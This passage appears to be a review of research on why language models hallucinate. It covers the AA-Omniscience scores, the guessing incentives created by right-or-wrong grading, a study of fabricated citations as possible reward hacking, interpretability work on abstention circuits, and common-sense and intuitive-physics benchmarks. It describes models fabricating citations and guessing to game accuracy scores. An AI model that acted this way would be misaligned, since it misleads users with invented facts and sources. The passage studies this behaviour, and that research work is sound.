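The GPTKB programs asked for facts but didn't measure whether a model abstains when it lacks them. The company Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program drafts the questions from authoritative publications and filters them for difficulty, and people review them. The models get no documents or tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

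Another model grades each answer. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. Two formulas then summarise the results:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

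The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. It measures how often a model gave a wrong answer among the questions it failed to get right. Suppose two models each face 100 questions and give no partial answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30/40 = 75% | 30 | 33% |
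| Model B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 5/50 = 10% | 45 | 9% |

Although Model A's rate is 75%, only a third of its answers are false. Model B gets fewer questions right but has the higher net score, because the formula subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. That weighting is a choice, and if the penalty were 0.4 points instead of 1, both models would score 48. Model A would win with any smaller penalty, which might suit someone brainstorming for a pub quiz. For a lawyer, one invented case could outweigh many correct citations, so Model B would win easily.

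Real models show the same contrast. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68% of all questions, but its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which, combined with its net score, implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

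Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) nevertheless describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, apparently because Carbon led on net score. Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results for September 2026, the lowest rate on the original version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters. It probably didn't know the answers to many of the questions, which were written for experts, so it almost certainly abstained on nearly all of them. A model that abstained every time would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues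 acknowledge that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company dropped the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the old version and 46 on the new one, which isn't evidence that the model improved. Within the old version, the best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026, which points to real progress. Because the questions are deliberately hard, the rates don't predict how often a model will be wrong about everyday ones.

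### When the reference is wrong

Curated sources are incomplete, biased and sometimes wrong, and each of these faults calls for a different precaution when using them as a standard of comparison.

Incompleteness is the easiest to quantify. Hu and colleagues found that 36.8% of a sample of GPTKB 2.0's entities were missing from Wikidata, and that 90.5% of the missing ones were verifiable on the web. If those shares hold for all 1.6 million entities, Wikidata lacks about 530,000 real ones. An evaluator who treated absence from Wikidata as proof of invention would count them all as fabrications, so the right verdict for a missing entity is "unknown".

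Bias in a knowledge base matters less for checking a single fact than for judging a model's coverage. Wikidata lists five men for every woman, but this doesn't make its entry for Canberra less reliable. It is a bad target for coverage because a model that matched its proportions would reproduce that imbalance, along with its large share of scholarly articles. Anyone who calls a model's coverage skewed has to choose a standard, such as the world's population, and defend it. Even that standard is debatable for historical figures, since most women in earlier centuries left few records.

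Errors in the reference limit what a score can show. If 2 of every 100 reference answers are wrong, a model that always stated the truth would score 98, while a model that matched the reference, mistakes included, would score 100. A gap of a point or two between models may therefore reflect errors in the reference. If developers trained both models on Wikipedia and the evaluator also uses Wikipedia, the scores won't reveal a mistake they all share. Some questions also have more than one defensible answer. Bolivia's constitutional capital is Sucre, but its government sits in La Paz, so an evaluator whose reference lists only one of them will mark a reasonable reply wrong.

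Aligning a model with curated knowledge is therefore a reasonable default, but evaluators shouldn't treat the source as final. When a model's answer differs from Wikidata, an evaluator can check Wikidata's citation, if it has one, and look for better evidence. Wikidata will sometimes be wrong, and an editor can then correct the entry for everyone who consults it. The correction won't change a model that developers trained to match the old entry.

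## Why language models fabricate instead of abstaining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The changing dates suggest that it had no stored answer, so it should have abstained.

Researchers have proposed three general explanations for why language models fabricate instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues make a statistical argument, that pretraining leads to errors about some facts even when the training text has no errors, and an incentive argument, that developers then judge models by tests that reward guessing. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make a computability argument, that every language model must be wrong about something. Other researchers have looked inside models for the point at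 which they start to answer or abstain.

### Generating statements and classifying them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, revises the first two arguments. The statistical argument assumes, in the model's favour, that every statement in the training text is valid. It then compares generating statements with classifying them as valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that does badly at classifying must also do badly at generating.

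Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. The proof has four steps:

1. Build a classification test. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E.
2. Turn the language model into a classifier. It labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise.
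3. Consider the errors that this classifier accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
4. Consider the valid statements that the classifier rejects. Suppose they make up 30% of the training source, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model also gives about 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The valid ones can absorb at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

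Together, the steps give:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training source that does.

Suppose people who write about Dana's birthday always give the date, but the model was trained on none of their text. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It gets half the test wrong, and twice that error is 1. The valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.55%. Nothing lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The model must therefore be wrong at least 99.45% of the time, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.73%.

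A model that always abstained would make no errors about Dana. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model would put all its probability on a response that the source never contains, which makes δ equal to 1. Pretraining discourages constant abstention, since the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model would abstain about as often as the writers did and guess the rest of the time.

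The argument therefore depends heavily on calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Most people use models that have also had post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for those.

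### A thousand birthdays

Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to facts that follow no pattern. A model can't work out Dana's birthday from her neighbour's, so it can only know the date if it has seen it. They use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts the training text lacks. The method uses the share of items seen exactly once, called the singleton rate, to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. For example, if a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 are the only one of their species on her list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

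Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, so the singleton rate is 0.2. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be about someone whose birthday never appeared. A model that guesses at random on those questions and answers the rest correctly has an error rate of 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

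The model may have memorised all 200 birthdays, which serve only to estimate how many others are missing. The singleton rate is a share of statements, not people. If the text covered 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements and the rate would be only 4.8%.

The full bound has correction terms, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For N training statements, it is:

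error ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For 1,000 statements, the third term is about 2.42, so the right-hand side is far below zero and the bound guarantees nothing. With a singleton rate of 20%, the right-hand side rises above zero only at about 330,000 statements. At 100 million statements, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% if the model is perfectly calibrated. For the 1,000-statement example, 19.9% isn't guaranteed, but it is still a reasonable expectation because Turing's estimate is off by at most 1/N on average.

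Some of the assumptions are unrealistic. Real training text contains errors, and real facts can be written in several ways, both of which should make the model err more often. But many facts are partly predictable, as when a surname suggests a nationality, so a guess can do better than chance. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users' questions and training text don't come from the same distribution, and suggest that error rates may then be even higher. The rates could instead be lower if users mostly ask easier questions, such as the birthdays of famous people, which appear many times in the training text.

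The singleton rate also doesn't explain invented citations well. Scholars and publishers mention the same book or article in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models often fabricate references. Kalai and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the cause may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same may be true of court decisions, because later opinions cite important ones repeatedly, yet ChatGPT still invented *Varghese*.

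Poor models can fail even when there is a clear pattern to learn. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The birthday argument doesn't apply here because no fact was missing from the training text.

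### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where pretraining taught it to guess. The incentive argument explains why this often doesn't happen:

- Most influential tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention.
- Under this rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.
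- Developers choose training methods and models partly by their scores on these tests.
- Developers therefore tend to favour models that guess.

The second premise is simple arithmetic, and Kalai and colleagues provide good evidence for the first. They reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale and may still score an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini abstained on many of them.

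The third premise is harder to establish. Developers surely pay attention to leaderboards, but their customers also complain about false answers, and some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already subtract points for errors. Measuring the effect of grading would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can expect to score:

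p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for this case, which is a slip, and the Nature version has the correct figure.) The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
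|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining. If wrong answers also score zero, guessing can only raise a model's expected score. If wrong answers lose three points, a model that is 75% confident gains nothing on average by answering, and one that is 50% confident should abstain. This assumes that the model can estimate its own chance of being right reasonably well. An overconfident model will still answer too often.

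Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the results of a simple method for reducing hallucinations. They asked a model each SimpleQA question twice and had the same model judge whether the two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the method returned the first one, and otherwise it abstained. They tested four models released in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5, the method lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, but the scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of all questions to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, even though it raises the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer loses a point. The other three models showed the same pattern.

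Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the double-checking. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The experiment shows that grading by accuracy makes a useful safeguard look harmful. It didn't change the models' training, so it can't show that such grading caused their overconfidence.

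The remedy also wouldn't cover every use. People who ask a chatbot about a court case rarely state how confident it should be, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A model could learn to abstain when a question comes with stated penalties and keep guessing otherwise.

### A test with fake citations

If training rewards answers that merely look well supported, models should invent more citations after post-training, especially when someone asks for sources. Naboulsi (2026) tested this prediction in four experiments in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. In this case, a model would score well by appearing to have sources when it doesn't. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model, which prevents a researcher from choosing the predictions after seeing the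 results.

The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third asked for well-known works and a third for real but obscure ones. The remaining third asked for works that don't exist, so any citation given in reply was fabricated. The study tested twelve open-weights models from three families, at stages of training from base model to reinforcement learning. Naboulsi later added three more. They had 8 to 72 billion parameters, so they were smaller than the leading commercial systems.

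Post-trained models fabricated at a rate of 56.7%, compared with 4.8% for base models. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 with the three extra models included. A control prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without citations had a much smaller effect. The gap between the two prompts was 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the originally registered one, so the size of this effect is less certain than its direction.

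Naboulsi also trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, without any information about whether the cited works existed. It gave the higher score to the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. An evaluator who counts sources without checking them would therefore reward fabrication. The experiment shows that such a reward could exist, but not that the companies behind these models used one.

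Naboulsi's main prediction was that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, which would distinguish the effect of incentives from a simple lack of knowledge. The study did not find this pattern, and with all fifteen models included, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The study had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so it could have missed a real effect, though probably not a large one.

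This failure is weaker evidence against the incentive argument than it might seem. The test compared obscure works with non-existent ones, assuming that the honest answer differs between them. But a model that can't recall an obscure work is in the same position as one asked about a non-existent work. It should abstain either way, and right-or-wrong grading would encourage it to guess either way. Naboulsi is careful not to attribute the failed prediction to Kalai and colleagues.

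A simpler explanation also fits the results. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so they supply citations when asked. A base model may continue the text without listing any sources, so it fabricates none. Naboulsi accepts that instruction-following could explain the findings and answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven".

The percentages call for some caution. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to check whether each cited work existed, and compared its judgments with labels from only one person. The model's searches became less reliable during the study, and it then sometimes failed to confirm real works, so the fabrication rates from that period are upper limits.

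### The computability argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make an argument that doesn't depend on training data or grading. They treat a language model as a function that takes a string of text and returns another. The truth is also a function, f, which gives the correct output for every input. A model hallucinates, in their sense, wherever its output differs from f. The argument then runs:

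- A language model is a computer program that always produces an output.
- For a suitable class of models, such as those whose running time stays within a certain limit, a program can list every member: h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. It can also list every possible input: s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.
- Define f so that its answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s answer, its answer to s₂ differs from h₂'s answer, and so on down the list.
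- Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input.

This is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to prove that no list can contain every real number. The list can include each stage of a model's training, so further training doesn't help. In a stronger version, f's answer to each input differs from the answers of all the models up to that point on the list. The fifth model is then wrong about s₅ and the infinitely many inputs after it.

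The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on ordinary facts. It constructs the truth function f to contradict the models' answers, and facts such as the capital of Australia aren't determined that way. The argument is more relevant to problems that are hard to compute. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key, where a model has no practical way to find the right answer but can still validly reply "I don't know."

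An infinite number of errors also doesn't imply a high error rate, because the error rate depends on how often people ask each question. Suppose a model correctly answers the million questions its users ask, but gives a wrong answer to every other possible string of text. It is wrong on infinitely many inputs, but its users never see an error.

Abstention weakens the argument further. "I don't know" is a hallucination under Xu and colleagues' definition whenever f gives some other answer, but not under Liu and colleagues' definition, because it makes no false claim about the world. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates in the second sense. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that accuracy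 will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining.

But such a system answers very few questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues. This work shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones.

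### Familiar names and the default refusal

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something inside it distinguishes what it can recall from what it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active when the model read the name of an athlete, film, city or song it could recall facts about, and others when it could recall nothing about the name.

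Ferrando and colleagues then added one of these features to the activations as the model ran. Adding an "unknown" feature led the chat version of Gemma to decline questions about people and places it could normally describe. Adding a "known" feature led it to invent details about unfamiliar names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They had extracted the features from the base model, so the signal existed before chat training, during which the model apparently learned to use it to decide when to refuse.

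*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) found a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features associated with being unable to answer were active by default when a user asked a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activated "known answer" features that suppressed these default features, and the model answered. When the name was an invented one, Michael Batkin, the default features stayed active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features themselves, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

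This mechanism may explain some fabrications, because a familiar name can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to features that responded to his name. They studied individual prompts in detail, so their evidence doesn't show what share of fabrications arise this way.

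These findings limit what follows from the statistical argument. A model that has never seen Dana's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, whatever its training. But the theorem doesn't rule out anything else, so the model may still detect that Dana is unfamiliar, which is enough to abstain. Familiarity helps less with someone like Karpathy, because the model has learned some facts about him but not others.

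### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) examined why models answer even when their activations contain signs that a question is unanswerable. It studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The unanswerable questions came from three collections: questions with no definite answer, questions paired with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and questions that needed several documents, one of which was missing. Each collection also had answerable questions for comparison.

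Nguyen and colleagues measured whether a model leaned towards answering or abstaining just before it produced its first token. They took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that typically begins an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know". They call the difference the commit-abstain margin, and a margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

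In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. Yet on average 27% of unanswerable questions still had a margin of at least zero, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. The models had some information about which questions were unanswerable, but often answered them anyway.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached a gate to every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) and every feed-forward block (the other main part of a layer). A gate at 1 leaves a component's output unchanged, and a gate at 0 removes it. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure for all the gates to close, and labelled the components whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting".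 When they instead added pressure for the gates to open, they labelled the components whose gates stayed closed "abstention-promoting". The two groups form the circuit, which made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

The commitment-promoting components tended to lie in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up a tendency to answer, and that later components counteract it but are often too weak. Their interventions support only part of this account. When they removed the abstention-promoting components, 17.1% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and 7.8% switched the other way, as the account predicts. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made models answer more, with 31.7% of decisions switching to an answer and only 3.4% to an abstention. If those components simply pushed towards answering, removing them should have made models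 answer less. The researchers suggest that these components also help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing them did reduce that separation much more than removing the same number of random components, but this explanation makes "commitment-promoting" at best a partial description of what they do.

Amplifying the components gave more intuitive results. With moderate amplification of the abstention-promoting group, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. The share of answerable questions on which they abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the models abstained more often without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Amplifying the commitment-promoting group shifted both errors by similar amounts in the opposite direction. Extreme amplification of that group almost eliminated abstention on answerable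 questions, but even multiplying the abstention-promoting group's output by 1,000 did not eliminate answers to unanswerable ones.

The strongest evidence that models fail to use information they have comes from a small separate network that Nguyen and colleagues trained to predict, from the circuit's activity alone, whether a question was answerable. It was right 81.4% of the time, against 69.2% for the models' own margins, and it cut mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A network trained on an equal number of components outside the circuit reached only about 69%, so the gain didn't come from the extra training alone. On two question sets not used in its training, the network's advantage over the margins shrank to 6.9 points.

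These results are evidence that the computability argument doesn't explain everyday hallucinations. The models answered many questions that a small program could have flagged from the models' own activations, so limits on what programs can compute did not make those errors unavoidable. The results apply less directly to the birthday example, because the question about Dana's birthday has an answer, even though the model can't answer it, and the study left out wrong answers to questions of that kind.

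The findings of Nguyen and colleagues also fit the incentive argument, since training that rewards guessing might well leave a model with a weak tendency to abstain. But all ten models were post-trained, and the study didn't compare them with their base versions, so the weakness could date from pretraining, when the models learned from text whose writers mostly knew what they wanted to say. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train copies of one base model under different penalties for wrong answers and then compare their circuits.

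## Common sense, intuitive physics and grounding

Common sense is the everyday knowledge that people share, together with the inferences they draw from it. Language models may lack some of it because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Projects such as Cyc and ConceptNet tried to record it by hand. Intuitive physics is the part of common sense that concerns objects. It consists of expectations that nobody has to teach, such as that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa.

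When a model gets something like this wrong, people often say that it "lacks" common sense. That can mean three different things, and a test for one may miss the others.

### Three ways to lack common sense

Suppose a story says that Ana drops a marble into a cup, turns the cup upside down over the kitchen table, and then carries the cup to the bedroom. The marble is still in the kitchen. A language model could lack the relevant common sense in any of these ways:

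- It has no internal representation of what happened to the marble. Nothing in its activations separates this story from one in which Ana keeps the cup upright, so it answers "the bedroom" to both.
- It has a representation but doesn't use it. A linear probe can tell from the activations whether the marble fell out, yet the model still answers "the bedroom".
- It reaches the correct answer, "the kitchen", by a shortcut. Its training text often mentioned things falling out of upturned containers, so it gives the same answer when Ana has first screwed a lid onto the cup.

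The commit-abstain study found something like the unused representation in real language models, which answered many questions despite internal signs that the questions were unanswerable. Showing that a representation is missing is harder, because a linear probe can fail even when the information is there in a form that only a more complex probe can read.

An ordinary test can't reveal that a model used a shortcut if the shortcut gives the right answer. A tester has to change the question so that the shortcut and the correct inference lead to different answers. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes plain failures from robustness failures, where a model seems to do well until someone makes a minor change. It reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini passed many standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs that GPT-3 had failed, but that simple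 changes to the tests still caused errors. Those models are now old too, so the finding is better evidence about how to test models than about what current ones can do.

### Winograd schemas

The best-known test of common sense uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big. "It" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers have to use what they know about containers. *WinoWhat* (2025), which presents a later set of such problems, lists three requirements for them. People must find the problem easy, word statistics must not favour either option, and a web search must not reveal the answer.

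The original Winograd Schema Challenge had 273 problems written by experts. Its organisers ran it as a competition only once, in 2016, with six systems and 60 pronoun problems. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reported that RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, scored 90.1% on the original problems after they fine-tuned it on a much larger collection of new problems in the same style.

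They also warned that this score probably overstated the model's common sense, because many problems contain accidental clues. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators," for example, a program that has only learned that "predators" often appears near "lions" will pick the right animal even if it can't work out who ate whom. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore filtered problems with such clues out of one version of their collection. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), a model trained on the filtered version did no better than chance on WinoGrande's validation problems. That suggests models had relied heavily on the clues, although filtering also left fewer problems to learn from.

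The review concluded that successful systems had shown they could work out pronouns in short passages, but not that they had common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) accepts that models have largely overcome the original challenge, but adds that pronoun problems may require only a small part of common sense. A model that scores 90% may therefore know how containers work, use a shortcut, or do some of both.

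### What the newer tests predict

Researchers responded by writing more tests. By 2022, one list had 157 benchmarks for common sense. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Social IQA has questions about people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA has questions about how to use objects. Other researchers then removed or reworded faulty questions in these tests.

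Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked whether models that score well on such tests also do well elsewhere. They gave 23 open-weights models four popular tests, including WinoGrande, along with a revised version of each. They then gave the models eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as keeping track of a character's false belief. They controlled for model size and for scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, since a generally better model may do better at everything.

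Scores on the common-sense tests helped predict performance on questions about false beliefs and on TRIP, a task about the plausibility of physical events. They predicted little about performance on sarcasm. They also did not predict results on a task about speakers' states of mind, but that task had only 31 questions, too few to rank 23 models reliably. The revised tests predicted performance no better than the originals did.

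The four original tests also ranked the models in nearly the same order, with an average correlation between tests of about 0.92, converted from the scale that Gevers and Daelemans use. A test about social life and a test about household objects shouldn't produce such similar rankings if they measure separate skills. Social IQA also wasn't especially good at predicting performance on social tasks. The tests probably measure a broad ability that better models have more of, plus some quirks of multiple-choice questions.

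The models in that study came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so their scores don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. *BrainBench* (March 2026) tested eight models from the Claude and GPT families on 100 trick questions that its makers believed people would find trivially easy. One category covers actions that defeat their own purpose, such as walking to a car wash and leaving the car at home. All eight models got the same three questions wrong in every run and the same ten right in every run. The other 87 got a mix of right and wrong answers.

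Some of the questions that every model failed belonged to the same category as questions that every model solved. This suggests that the wording of particular questions misled the models, not that they lacked a general grasp of, say, self-defeating actions. *BrainBench* has only five questions per category and no human baseline. It shows that models released by early 2026 still had some gaps in everyday reasoning, but not how often those gaps affect ordinary users or whether they remain in the stronger models that both companies have released since March.

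### Infants, cups and impossible videos

Babies can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists study what they expect by measuring how long they look at an event. This method is called violation of expectation. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge and hid a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the space where the box stood than when it stopped against the box. The psychologists inferred that the infants expected the hidden box to still be there.

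Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, adapted the method for AI systems, using 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos. The videos test four principles:

- Permanence: an object still exists when it is out of sight.
- Immutability: an object keeps its shape and structure.
- Continuity: an object moves smoothly through space and time, without jumping from one place to another.
- Solidity: an object can't pass through another solid object.

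The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle, and it then either rolls straight on or changes course. Rolling straight on is possible only if the path is clear, and changing course is possible only if the ball hits the obstacle. A system therefore can't score well just by favouring one of the two endings.

A language model that accepts only text can't take this test. Vision-language models, which also accept images or video, can answer in words, so Bordes and colleagues asked them whether each video was plausible. Video predictors fill in missing or future parts of a video but don't produce words, so researchers use the size of the prediction error as a stand-in for surprise. A predictor passes if its error is larger for the impossible video than for the possible one.

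The table gives the percentage of correct judgments, where guessing would score 50%. The last column shows results on the original IntPhys test, which has simpler scenes.

| | Type | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 96.4 | 92.4 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Vision-language model | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | Vision-language model | 53.8 | 53.2 | |
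| Qwen-VL 2.5 | Vision-language model | 52.3 | 49.1 | |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video predictor | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| V-JEPA | Video predictor | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Video predictor | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | Video predictor | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |

The main-set scores overstate the models' performance, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. The comparison with people also puts the vision-language models at a disadvantage, because people watched the whole video while the models received a limited number of frames and may have missed the crucial moment. However, extra frames made most of the models less accurate, so missing frames can't fully explain why they did worse than people.

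V-JEPA's fall from 98% to about 54% is the most informative result in the table. What it learned was enough for simple scenes but not for realistic ones, where objects stay hidden for longer and the camera may move. Bordes and colleagues suggest limited short-term memory is part of the reason. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current vision-language models would do.

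*PhyGround* (2026) provides some evidence about a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compares the model's ratings of AI-generated videos with people's, on a scale that goes up to 5. In one video, a frisbee tumbles along the ground. People gave it 1 for realistic gravity, but Gemini gave it 5. In another, two steel ball bearings collide and come to rest. People rated the collision 4.7, but Gemini rated it 1 on the grounds that it violated conservation of momentum. Gemini's low rating may be justified, because real steel balls usually bounce off each other. These are individual cases, so they give no error rate, and the second suggests that human ratings of realism aren't a perfect reference.

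### Does practice with blocks help?

Children push, drop and stack objects as well as watch them, which has led some researchers to suggest that models need to interact with things too. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues tested this idea in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), using Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained adapters on computer-generated images of towers of two to four coloured cubes, with one cube out of place.

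Some copies of the model learned by trial and error. Each copy stated how far to move the misplaced cube, and a formula gave it a higher reward the closer the cube ended up to the best position. Other copies learned from examples of the best move. In a separate task, copies trained by each method judged whether a tower was stable.

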